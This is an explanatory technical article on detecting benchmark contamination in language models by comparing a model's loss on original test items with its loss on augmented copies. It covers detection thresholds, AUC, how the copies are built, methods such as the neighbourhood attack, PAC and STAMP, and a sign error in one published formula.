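# Detecting contaminated benchmarks by comparing a model's loss on original and augmented items, and how the threshold decides the verdict

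## What contamination is and how loss can reveal it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers, customers and researchers use to compare language models. MMLU, for example, has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. A benchmark is contaminated for a particular model if its items were in that model's training text. The model's score then reflects both its ability and its memorization of the test, and the score alone does not show how much each contributes.

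One way to look for contamination is to check whether a model predicts the exact wording of a benchmark item better than it predicts slightly altered copies. The check doesn't require the training data, but it gives a number for each item, so someone has to choose a cut-off for what counts as evidence of memorisation. Much of the difficulty is in choosing that cut-off, because the same value can make a benchmark look clean for one dataset or model family and contaminated for another, even when the exposure was the same.

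### How test items reach the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways that benchmark items get into training data. Web scrapers collect the repository files in which creators publish their benchmarks. Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups repeat the questions, sometimes reworded. Instruction-tuning sets, the requests and answers that developers use to train a model to follow instructions, can contain benchmark-like questions. Some practitioners deliberately include test items to climb a leaderboard. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a work on benchmark validity, rates contamination as likely even without bad faith.

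Keeping a benchmark out of later training data is hard because people copy it into other repositories, discuss it in forums and build new datasets from it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that even a gated benchmark, one whose owners restrict access, can enter training data indirectly, for instance when a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

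Training data may contain a test item in a form other than its published text. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes between exact copies of test items, rewordings with the same meaning, and items that are only related, such as those in the other half of a randomly split benchmark. Comparing a model's loss on an item with its loss on altered versions mainly detects exact copies, because it tests whether the loss is lower for the original wording than for others.

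Contamination can raise a model's score above its real ability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions of a certain kind, and has also memorised the answers to a random 30% of the benchmark. It gets all of the memorised questions right and 60% of the rest, which makes 72% overall. It therefore ranks above another model that can solve 65% of such questions but has memorised none. People use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on questions outside the benchmark, and correct answers to memorised questions don't help them do that.

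### Loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and the loss on a text is the average loss over its tokens.

If a model assigns the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four tokens of a text, the token losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss on the text is their average, 1.15. If the developer then trains the model on this text and the probabilities rise to 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.22. Most of the fall comes from the two tokens that were hardest to predict before training.

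Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training texts, so the loss can help reveal what those texts were. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly by training small models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text to which they had added between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. They estimated from fitted curves that even unlimited training on the clean text would have left the loss on the test set at about 3.59. Adding a single copy of the test set brought the loss below that level for almost all the models.

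### Members, non-members and two error rates

Membership inference is deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others non-members. The technique comes from privacy research, where the worry is that someone could learn from a model whose records it was trained on. The simplest version flags every text whose loss is below a chosen threshold as a member. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) traces this version to a 2018 paper by Yeom and colleagues.

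Such a detector can wrongly flag a non-member or miss a member. Its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of members it flags. Suppose three members have losses of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0, and three non-members have losses of 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. If the detector flags losses below a threshold of 1.5, it flags two of the three members and one of the three non-members. Lowering the threshold to 1.1 removes the false positive, but the detector then flags only one member.

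Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-member. In the example, the member has the lower loss in six of the nine possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. A high AUC means that the scores mostly rank members as more suspicious than non-members. It doesn't determine which threshold an auditor should use, and a detector with a good AUC can still produce a bad verdict if the threshold is poorly chosen.

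By this measure, raw loss works much better when items are repeated many times in the training data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used the Hubble models, which are pairs of language models. Both models in a pair share a training recipe, except that the developers inserted benchmark items into the training data of one of them. On three benchmarks, the AUC of raw loss was between 0.53 and 0.55 for items inserted once, about 0.7 for items inserted 16 times, and at least 0.995 for items inserted 64 or 256 times.

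The near-chance result for single insertions does not necessarily contradict what Schaeffer and colleagues found after one copy. They averaged the loss over an entire test set, whereas an AUC compares one item with another. Their largest model also trained on only about 7 billion tokens, against 500 billion for the Hubble models that Wei and colleagues analysed, so one copy made up a far larger share of the training data. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued training on fresh text, the effect of contamination weakened.

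### Which models allow the test

To compute the loss on a benchmark item, an auditor needs the model's log-probability for each token of a text the auditor supplies. Anyone who can download a model's weights can get these numbers, but most commercial interfaces do not provide them. According to OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, its chat interface offers log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates, not for those in the prompt. An older interface, described in *Create completion*, can return the prompt along with the output and has an option for log-probabilities. However, that page lists only three old models, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three.

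Other providers are no less restrictive about token probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude return none, Microsoft's Azure service returns them for the five most likely tokens, and GPT-4 and Gemini return them for the twenty most likely. Gemini may since have become more restrictive. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports getting no probabilities from those two models, though the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. Even a list of the twenty most likely tokens is a poor substitute for full probabilities, because the improbable tokens that contribute most to the loss are also the most likely to be missing from the list.

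Outsiders can therefore run the test on models with downloadable weights, such as the Qwen and Gemma families, but only the developers can run it on most closed models. Other tests need only generated text. In one, described in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), the tester gives the model the beginning of a document, collects several continuations and counts how much of their wording matches the real one. Text-only tests have had mixed results at best. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared several on the same data and found AUCs of about 0.5 for all of them.

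### Why a low loss is not enough

Some texts are easy to predict whether or not a model has trained on them. In a hypothetical example, a plain sentence about children walking to school has a loss of 1.2 in a model that has never trained on it, while a dense question about bankruptcy law has a loss of 3.1 before the model trains on it and 2.2 afterwards. Any loss threshold that flags the memorised law question also flags the unseen sentence. Mattern and colleagues, following earlier work by Carlini and others, note that these differences between texts largely outweigh the effect of training on them.

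In their own experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, on half of a collection of news summaries (the members) and held out the other half (the non-members). They did the same with tweets and with Wikipedia excerpts. When they set the threshold so that raw loss flagged 1% of non-members, it caught 3.5% of the members among the news summaries. Among the Wikipedia excerpts it caught 1.06%, hardly better than the 1% expected from flagging texts at random.

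The remedy is to compare each loss with an estimate of what it would have been without exposure. There are two main ways to get that estimate. One is to measure the loss of a second model, called a reference model, on the same text. The text is probably easy if both models have a low loss on it, and suspect if only the model under test does. The other is to measure the loss of the model under test on altered copies of the text, here called augmented versions (Mattern and colleagues call them neighbours). An easy sentence stays easy when a word is replaced, but the loss on a memorised sentence should rise somewhat. Researchers have tried other corrections, including one based on how far a text compresses, but these two are the most relevant to the problem.

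Mattern and colleagues compared them on the same data, with these AUCs:

| What the detector used | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss alone | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Reference model: GPT-2 without the extra training | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Reference models trained on similar texts (two tries) | 0.78 and 0.75 | 0.81 and 0.77 | not tried |
| Reference model trained on other texts from the same collection | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
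| Augmented versions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

An ideal reference model is clearly the best tool here, but it is hard to get. It has to resemble the model under test in nearly everything except exposure to the items being tested. Building one requires text from the same source as the original training data, which outsiders seldom have. The reference model outperformed the augmented versions only when it predicted unseen text almost exactly as well as the model under test. For public benchmarks, a ready-made reference model may also have trained on the benchmark.

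Augmented versions avoid all this because the auditor compares losses from a single model. Whatever that model learned from its training data affects the original and the copies alike, so the auditor needs no second model with matching training data. (Mattern and colleagues did use a second model, BERT, to suggest replacement words, but an off-the-shelf copy was enough.) The auditor does have to assume that the model did not train on the copies, and that a model trained on neither the original nor the copies would find them about equally predictable. If the copies are slightly clumsier than the original, the original has the lower loss even without memorisation.

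No comparison can detect contamination that left almost no trace in the model. Wei and colleagues used a nearly perfect reference model, the uncontaminated twin, and still reached an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.56 for items inserted once, where 0.5 is chance.

The use of altered copies in membership inference goes back at least to work on images. Developers often train image models on flipped and cropped versions of each picture, a practice called data augmentation. In *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reasoned that such a model has fitted the whole set of versions, so a detector should use the model's losses on all of them. One of their detectors averages those losses and flags a picture if the average is low. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, their approach was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 61.9% for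 the best earlier method and 50% for guessing.

Yu and colleagues used augmentation differently. Their altered copies were themselves training data, so a low loss on them suggested membership. In the text method, the copies stand for text the model has not trained on, so a low loss on them makes the original look less suspicious. A developer who trained on many rewordings of a benchmark could therefore lower the losses on the copies too, and the comparison would then show little.

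### Three questions behind one verdict

"This benchmark is contaminated" can mean that the training data included a particular item, that it included the whole benchmark, or that exposure raised the model's score. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A verdict on a single item is the hardest to support, because one exposure leaves such a weak trace. Averaging over a thousand items can reveal a shift in loss that is too small to show that any one of them is contaminated. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes methods that pool a benchmark's items in this way and compare them with a set of similar texts known to be unseen, but the three dataset-level methods tested in the paper gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 checks. A positive result for the benchmark also does not identify the items responsible.

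Contamination can lower a model's loss without raising its score. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, one copy of the test set was enough to lower the loss, but scores stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies and rose sharply only at around a hundred. Wei and colleagues point out that contamination changes nothing on a question the model would have answered correctly anyway.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tried to isolate contamination's effect on the score. Each of 2,048 newly written sets of programming tasks depended on a private fact that had four candidate answers and could not be worked out from the task. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two versions, giving each the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points from about 25%, the level of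 guessing. On the database tasks, Mistral 7B gained 3.22 points and Gemma 4 31B gained 10.66 from the same training records. On the Python tasks, Mistral gained more. Singh tuned some settings separately for each combination, so the models may not explain all of the difference, but the same exposure clearly inflated scores by different amounts.

The gains in Singh's experiment persisted when the tasks were reworded, while those that Schaeffer and colleagues observed vanished when they rephrased the problems. This is probably because Singh's models needed to retain only a short fact, which was just as useful under a new wording, whereas the MATH models were reproducing whole solutions that they could recall only from the original text.

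## Making augmented versions of a benchmark item

The test requires that a model trained on neither the original item nor its augmented versions have, on average, the same loss on both. Mattern and colleagues express this requirement in terms of plausibility, asking for copies that are about as likely as the original to appear in ordinary text.

No method of making copies meets the requirement exactly. It helps to split the gap that an auditor observes, the mean loss on the copies minus the loss on the original, into three parts:

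gap = b + m − s

Here b is the gap the model would show if it had trained on neither the original nor the copies, m is how much training lowered the loss on the original, and s is how much it lowered the loss on the copies. The auditor wants to know m but can measure only the total gap. The test requires b to be zero and assumes that s is small.

Suppose training on an item lowered its loss by 0.3 and left the loss on its augmented copies unchanged. The gap, which is the loss on the copies minus the loss on the original, is then b + 0.3, where b is the gap for a model that never saw the item. If the copies are harder to predict than the original and b is 1.2, the gap is 1.5 for this item and 1.2 for a similar item the model never saw. If the copies are easier and b is −0.4, the gaps are −0.1 and −0.4. A threshold of 0.2 flags both items in the first case and neither in the second, although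 the model had seen only one of them in each case.

### Six ways to alter a question

*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses this biology question as an example: "All of the following are examples of connective tissue EXCEPT". The options are ligaments, muscle, blood and cartilage, and the answer is muscle. The table shows how each method might change the question.

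| Method | The question afterwards | What stays the same | Likely change in loss if the model saw neither version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | All of the following are types of connective tissue EXCEPT | Grammar, meaning and all but one word | Small, in either direction |
| Token swaps | All connective the are following examples EXCEPT of tissue of | The words, but not their order | Clear rise |
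| Deletion | All of the following are examples connective tissue EXCEPT | The order of the remaining words | Usually a rise |
| Duplication | All of the following are examples of connective connective tissue EXCEPT | Every word, in order | Rise for a doubled word, fall for a doubled passage |
| Machine paraphrase | Which of these is not a type of connective tissue? | Meaning | Often a fall |
| Reordering options | Unchanged, but cartilage is now option A and ligaments option D | Every word of the question and options | Small, probably a rise |

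Word replacement comes closest to meeting the requirement for ordinary prose. Mattern and colleagues used BERT, a masked language model trained to fill in missing words, to choose replacements. If a word is simply blanked out, BERT has no information about what it meant. With "connective" blanked out, BERT might predict "muscle" or "nerve", and either would change the question.

To address this, they left the word in place but applied dropout to it, setting each of the numbers that represent the word inside BERT to zero with a probability of 0.7. Enough information about the word remains to steer BERT towards substitutes with a similar meaning. They then scored each substitute by dividing its probability by one minus the probability of the original word. If BERT gives the original word "examples" a probability of 0.8 and "types" 0.1, "types" scores 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. They kept the 100 highest-scoring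 substitutes, each of which produces a version of the item with one word changed.

BERT's substitutions still bias the comparison somewhat. BERT tends to propose common words, so replacing a rare term can lower the loss. But exam questions are full of stock phrases such as "all of the following", and almost any change to such a phrase raises the loss. An auditor should also leave numbers, technical terms, and words like "EXCEPT" unchanged, since a fluent substitute can change the right answer.

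### Swaps, deletions and repetitions

Random swaps aren't designed to meet the requirement. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*, swap two randomly chosen tokens and repeat this until the number of swaps is 0.3 times the number of tokens. A 20-token question gets six swaps, which typically move nearly half of its tokens. They want the copies to look unlike anything in the training data, and they argue that such disturbances "confuse the model".

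Broken grammar raises a model's loss on members and non-members alike, because a misplaced token is improbable in its new position and makes the tokens after it harder to predict. In the terms above, this is a large positive b.

This doesn't necessarily spoil the ranking of items. If b were the same for every item, members would still have larger gaps than non-members, and in Ye and colleagues' comparison, swaps separated the two better than word replacement or deletion did. But a gap above zero is no longer evidence of membership by itself, and b is unlikely to be the same for every item, because a swap does more damage to a tightly worded sentence than to a list of chemical names. An auditor who uses swaps therefore has to measure the gap on unseen items of the same kind.

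Deletion has a less predictable effect because it also changes which tokens enter the average. The four-token text from the previous section has token losses of 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. If the other losses stay the same, deleting the third token raises the average to 1.46, and deleting the fourth lowers it to 0.77. In practice the other losses change too, because the words around the cut no longer fit together well. Most random deletions remove common words, which are easy to predict, so the average usually rises.

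Duplicating a word raises the loss because it looks like a typing error, but duplicating a whole sentence or question lowers the average loss because language models are good at repeating text from earlier in their input. If an unseen question has a loss of 3.0 and its immediate repetition has a loss of 0.2, the average over both is about 1.6. Duplication is a poor basis for the test because this drop comes from copying within the input, not from the training data.

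### Machine paraphrases

A language model's paraphrase stays grammatical and, if done well, keeps the meaning. Mattern and colleagues rejected paraphrasing because it changes sentence structure, which also affects the loss. A second problem is that text from a language model consists largely of words to which such models assign high probability. The paraphrase can therefore have a lower loss than the original, which is usually written by a human, even if the model under test was trained on the original.

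Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, showed how strong this effect can be on GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open model whose training data is public. On Wikipedia text by human writers, raw loss separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.66. They then had a language model continue the first 30 tokens of each non-member and used the results as the non-members instead. With Llama 3.1 as the writer, the AUC fell to 0.20, which means that the unseen machine text had lower loss than the member text in about four of every five pairs. With GPT-3.5 as the writer, the AUC was 0.39. The effect was weaker on scientific papers, where the AUC with GPT-3.5 text was 0.61.

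These were free continuations, whereas a paraphrase has to keep the content of the original, including its rare names and terms, so the fall in loss is probably smaller. Even so, if the copies start with a lower loss than the original, b is negative, and memorisation has to outweigh that difference before the item looks suspicious. Machine paraphrases therefore tend to hide contamination, unlike swaps, which tend to produce false alarms.

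The bias reverses when a language model wrote the original benchmark. Naseh and Mireshghallah point out that DetectGPT, a tool for recognising machine-written text, works much like this test. It alters a passage slightly and checks how far its probability falls. Machine-written passages tend to be more probable than their close variants, so a synthetic benchmark compared with word-replaced copies could appear memorised even if the model has never seen it.

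In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) measured how much original questions differ from machine rephrasings without using the model under test. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using only which words each text contained. Its AUC was 0.83 or 0.84 on three benchmarks (MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K) and 0.66 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. One of their example rephrasings also damaged the question by dropping its reference to the answer options. The original asked which "of the following" human cells cannot do, and the rephrasing asked only what human cells are unable to do.

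### Reordering the options

Multiple-choice items can be changed less, by only reordering the options. Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, all with the same words and the same question. Ni and colleagues base their option-order test on the argument that a model trained on none of these orders will give them similar probabilities, because the options don't follow from one another.

The argument is reasonable for ligaments and cartilage. It is weaker for numbers, which question writers often list from smallest to largest, and for "all of the above", which nearly always comes last. The published order is then more natural, so an unseen original has a slightly lower loss than most of its reordered copies. In *AnesSuite* (2025), a collection of anaesthesiology questions, the original order was the most probable one in about 10% of items for most models, compared with the 4% expected by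 chance. The paper treats this as a sign of little leakage, but a preference for natural orders could account for some or all of the excess.

Another drawback is the amount of computation required. Testing every order takes 24 computations for an item with four options and 120 for an item with five. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) proposes two variants that need less computation and reports that changing the main setting of one of them had little effect on accuracy.

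### When close variants were in the training data

So far we have assumed that the copies are new to the model. But a popular question circulates in many slightly different forms, and training on one form affects the loss on the others.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, found that near-copies of a passage strengthened a model's memory of it. They inserted invented passages of 100 tokens ten times each into a collection of books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. When the ten insertions were identical, a detector recognised the passages with an AUC of 0.90. When nine of the ten differed from the reference passage by four tokens each, the AUC was still 0.87. With 32 tokens changed in each, it was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for passages inserted only once.

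A model that has memorised a question will probably also have a lower loss on a version with one word changed, so s is above zero and the gap understates the exposure.

Training on variants of an item can also make the original look memorised when it was not in the training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on passages from CC-News, a collection of news articles. Many of these passages had near-duplicates, for example because several outlets had printed the same story. The researchers set a threshold that flagged 5% of passages when neither the passage nor its near-duplicates were in the training data. When they trained on the near-duplicates but left out the passage itself, raw loss flagged 99% of the passages, and a score that compared each passage with eight machine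 paraphrases flagged 58%.

The paraphrases helped only partly, because the near-duplicates had lowered the loss on the passage but not on its paraphrases. They also made it harder to tell whether the exact passage was present alongside near-duplicates. The AUC for this fell from 0.90 with raw loss to 0.58 with the paraphrase comparison. Shared wording seems to matter most here. In a further run, the researchers replaced the near-duplicates in the training data with paraphrases that shared almost no five-word sequences with the passage, and raw loss flagged only 10%.

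A benchmark auditor may accept some of these errors. If a model trained on a question with two words changed, the claim that it trained on the published text is false, but the model was still exposed to the question.

The same study reports a larger effect, though in image classifiers rather than language models. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10, with and without particular target pictures, then scored augmented versions of each target. The scores of networks that had trained on the target and those that had not differed by 2.38 when the training data held no near-duplicates of the target, and by 0.26 when it did. When near-duplicates were present, the networks learned from them nearly everything that the target would have added.

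Language models keep more of a trace of the exact item than image models do. With near-duplicates present in both cases, the AUC was 0.75 for the exact text on CC-News and 0.52, close to chance, for the exact picture. To find out why, the researchers trained GPT-2 on the same news items in two ways. The corresponding AUC was 0.53 when it learned to sort them into categories and 1.00 when it learned to predict their text. Learning to predict every token leaves a record of the exact wording that learning to sort does not. An auditor should therefore expect near-duplicates to distort the comparison in a language model, but not to cause a fall as large as 2.38 to 0.26.

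### STAMP: writing both sides by machine

A benchmark's creator can avoid comparing human writing with machine paraphrases by having a machine write both versions. Rastogi and colleagues propose a method called STAMP that does this. Before release, a language model writes several rephrasings of every item. The creator publishes one, chosen at random, and keeps the rest private. For a model that has trained on none of them, the published version should not be systematically easier, so b should average out to zero over the benchmark. Consistent with this, the word-based classifier barely distinguished public from private versions, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

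Each rephrasing also carries a watermark. As the model writes, the software slightly raises the probability of a set of words determined by a secret key, which is different for each version. This makes the wordings more distinct and a little less predictable, which should make the published version easier to memorise.

To test a model, the creator computes its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the public version of each item and subtracts its average perplexity on the private versions. The creator then uses a paired t-test to check whether these differences are negative on average. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had no exposure.

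Rastogi and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They continued training it on 6.7 billion tokens of web text, into which they had inserted 1,000 rephrased items from each of four benchmarks. Each item appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text.

| Comparison | TriviaQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 0.00012 | 0.00028 | 0.0007 | 0.0000066 |
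| STAMP without watermarks | 0.02 | 0.0051 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
| PaCoST, an earlier test that compares originals with rephrasings | 0.0016 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

STAMP detected contamination from all four benchmarks at the usual threshold of 0.05, while PaCoST detected it from only one. STAMP raised no false alarm on the version of Pythia without the extra training, where its p-values were between 0.31 and 0.54. It also raised none on unused items from the same benchmarks, even though they carried the same watermark as the inserted ones. The evidence comes entirely from pooling items. Standard membership scores, applied to one item at a time, gave AUCs of about 0.5, which is chance level.

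STAMP can't test for exposure to the original version of MMLU or any other benchmark that is already public. MMLU was released in one human wording, with no private versions made by the same process. Rephrasing it today would again mean comparing human text with machine text. Releasing a new public version would allow a test for exposure to that version, but not to the original, which has been online for years.

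### How many copies, how large a change, and which part

An auditor of an existing benchmark still has to choose how many copies of each item to make. More copies give a steadier estimate of the average loss, with diminishing returns. On the news summaries, with a threshold that flagged 1% of non-members, Mattern and colleagues caught 2.98% of members with five copies, 6.65% with 25, 8.19% with 50 and 8.29% with 100. Rastogi and colleagues saw little improvement beyond five private versions, probably because their test already averages over hundreds of items. For a verdict on single items, 25 to 50 copies seem worth the computation. Extra copies reduce noise but don't correct b, so averaging over a hundred ungrammatical copies still gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

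An augmented copy should differ enough from the original that memorising the original doesn't also lower the copy's loss, but not so much that its loss changes for other reasons. In Mattern and colleagues' experiment, replacing one word detected 8.29% of members on the news summaries, while replacing two detected 4.09% and replacing three detected 4.18%. Those texts were short, and longer items may need several replacements. In a 150-token question, a replacement that raises the loss on one token by 3 raises the average by only 0.02.

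Which part of an item to alter depends partly on how the model might have been exposed to it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the whole text, including the question. In the fine-tuning that Ye and colleagues describe, it learns to predict only the answer, so it may retain little of the question's wording, and the auditor should compute the loss on the answer. But if the answer is a single fact, the model may recall it just as well after a rewording, as Singh's models did. In that case, the altered copies have the same low loss as the original.

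Changing an item's facts or answer is risky, since a capable model has a lower loss on a correct answer than on a wrong one even if it has never seen the item. One GSM8K problem gives the ratio of two people's ages as 7 to 11 and their total as 162, and asks for the older one's age in ten years, which is 109. If an automatic replacement changes 162 to 172, 109 is no longer correct, and the loss on 109 rises in any model that can do the arithmetic. For most benchmarks, it is safer to reword the question and keep its facts and answer the same. If the auditor reorders multiple-choice options, they also have to update the letter of the correct answer wherever it appears.

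## Scoring an item by the difference in loss

The auditor computes the model's loss on the original item and on each altered copy, then combines these losses into a score. The simplest score is the gap from the previous section, the mean loss on the copies minus the loss on the original.

Mattern and colleagues call their version a neighbourhood attack and write the subtraction the other way round. Their detector flags a text if

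loss on the original − mean loss on the copies < γ

where γ is the threshold. Memorisation makes the left side more negative, so lower values are more suspicious. Reversing the sign gives

difference score = mean loss on the copies − loss on the original

and the detector now flags a text if the score is above −γ. A γ of −0.10 in their notation is a threshold of 0.10 here.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.10 on an exam question and losses of 2.31, 2.24, 2.42, 2.05 and 2.28 on five augmented copies. The copies average 2.26, so the difference score is 0.16. A threshold of 0.10 flags the question as contaminated but a threshold of 0.20 doesn't, and we can't tell from the six losses which threshold is better.

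The score is an average per token, so a score of 0.16 means that the model gives the original's tokens probabilities about 17% higher, on a geometric average, than the copies' tokens. Over a 40-token question this compounds, making the original about 600 times as probable as a typical copy. Even a ratio this large is not strong evidence of contamination, because replacing a single common word with a rarer one can easily produce it in a model that has never seen the question.

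### Dividing by the spread of the copies

The difference score can be refined by dividing it by the standard deviation of the copies' losses. In the example the standard deviation is 0.135, so the scaled score is 0.16/0.135, or 1.18, which means the original's loss is 1.18 standard deviations below the copies' average. Ye and colleagues used this scaled form when they reimplemented the neighbourhood attack to compare it with their own method.

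Scaling mainly corrects for differences in how strongly the alterations affect the loss. Suppose the same question had an introduction that doubled its length, and the five replacements changed the total loss by the same amounts as before. The difference score would fall to 0.08 because it would be averaged over twice as many tokens, and a threshold of 0.10 would no longer flag the question. The standard deviation would also halve, so the scaled score would still be 1.18.

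Scaling also limits the damage from a single bad copy. If a clumsy replacement had raised the third copy's loss from 2.42 to 3.42, the difference score would have risen from 0.16 to 0.36, enough to pass both thresholds. The scaled score would have fallen to 0.66, because the bad copy increases the spread by a larger factor than it increases the difference.

Scaling does not remove the bias b, the gap a model would show if it had trained on neither version. Suppose random swaps give an unseen question a difference score of 1.2, and the copies' losses have a standard deviation of 0.2. The scaled score is then 1.2 / 0.2 = 6, which looks like very strong evidence of memorisation even though the difference comes entirely from the swaps breaking the question's grammar.

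Dividing the difference in loss by the spread of the losses on the augmented copies can also introduce differences between items. If training lowered the loss on two questions by 0.16 each, but the losses on the first question's copies vary twice as much as those on the second's, the first question's scaled score is half as large. The spread depends on the dataset's wording and on the model, so a fixed threshold on the scaled score corresponds to different amounts of memorisation across datasets and models.

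With only five copies, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If the losses follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 0.08 to 0.39, which would put the scaled score anywhere between 0.4 and 2. The score also depends on which formula is used for the standard deviation. The 0.135 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, one less than the number of copies, and taking the square root. Some software divides by five, which gives a standard deviation of 0.121 and a score of 1.32. An auditor who borrows a threshold therefore needs to know which formula it was meant for.

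If all six losses came from the same normal distribution, the original would score 1.18 or higher about one time in six. A threshold of 1.18 would therefore flag about 170 of 1,000 unseen questions.

### The original experiment

The 2023 GPT-2 experiment described earlier was the first to test the difference score on language models. Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets or 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts. They compared the loss on each text with the loss on 100 altered copies and did not divide the difference by the spread.

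The table gives the percentage of members that each score caught when they set the threshold to flag a fixed percentage of non-members.

| Non-members flagged | Score | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Raw loss | 3.50% | 2.08% | 1.06% |
| 1% | Difference score | 8.29% | 7.35% | 2.32% |
| 0.1% | Raw loss | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | Difference score | 1.73% | 1.43% | 0.27% |

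The difference score was clearly better than raw loss, especially at the stricter setting, where raw loss did no better than flagging texts at random. Comparing each text with its own augmented copies removes from the top of the list many texts that rank there only because they are easy to predict.

Even so, the difference score missed most members. On the news summaries, it detected about 4,970 of the 60,000 members at a false-positive rate of 1%, although the model had been fine-tuned directly on all of them. At that rate, it also wrongly flagged 600 of the 60,000 non-members.

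A further run suggests that the score detects memorisation and not just some feature of the member texts. The researchers retrained the model on the news summaries with differential privacy, which limits each training text's influence on the model. The share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 8.29% to 1.52% under a loose privacy setting and to 1.29% under a stricter one, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

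These detection rates depend on thresholds that the researchers could choose because they knew which texts were non-members. Someone testing a downloaded model on a public benchmark usually doesn't know this.

### Polarized Augment Calibration

Averaging the loss over all tokens dilutes the evidence, because a model predicts many tokens well whether or not it has seen the text. Ye and colleagues therefore look only at the extremes. Their method, Polarized Augment Calibration (PAC), works as follows:

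1. Make five copies of the item by swapping random pairs of tokens, with 0.3 swaps per token.
2. Compute the log-probability of every token in the original.
3. Average the log-probabilities of the most probable 5% of tokens, and separately those of the least probable 30%.
4. Subtract the lower average from the higher one. The result is the "polarized distance".
5. Do the same for each copy, and compare the original's distance with the average distance of the copies.

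Training on a text tends to raise the probabilities of its hardest tokens most, which shrinks the distance. Swapping tokens in a memorised text makes many of its tokens improbable again, and the distance grows. A large increase from the original to the copies suggests that the text was in the training data.

In an invented example, a model has memorised one 20-token question and has never seen another of the same length. The most probable 5% of each question's tokens is one token, and the least probable 30% is six.

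| | Memorised question | Unseen question |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the most probable token | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Average for the six least probable tokens | −3.12 | −4.02 |
| Distance for the original | 3.10 | 4.00 |
| Average distance for the copies | 7.40 | 7.60 |
| Copies minus original | 4.30 | 3.60 |

The memorised question has the higher score, as it should, but both scores are far above zero because the swaps broke the grammar of both questions. A threshold of 4 would flag only the memorised question, while a threshold of 1 would flag both.

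PAC needs token probabilities, but some interfaces return them only for the few most likely tokens. Ye and colleagues also propose a way to recover the others when the interface lets the user add a bias to any token. They raise the bias on the token they want until it just enters the list of likely tokens. If it takes a bias of 6 to match a token whose log-probability is −0.5, the hidden log-probability is about −6.5. They used this technique to apply PAC to GPT models. It takes many queries per item and doesn't work where a provider returns no probabilities.

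### The printed formula has the wrong sign

The equations in Ye and colleagues' paper are inconsistent. Equation 5 defines the distance as in step 4, so the distance can't be negative. But the decision rule subtracts the copies' average distance from the original's and flags an item if the result is above the threshold. In the example, this gives −4.30 for the memorised question and −3.60 for the unseen one, so the rule would flag the unseen question first as the threshold is lowered.

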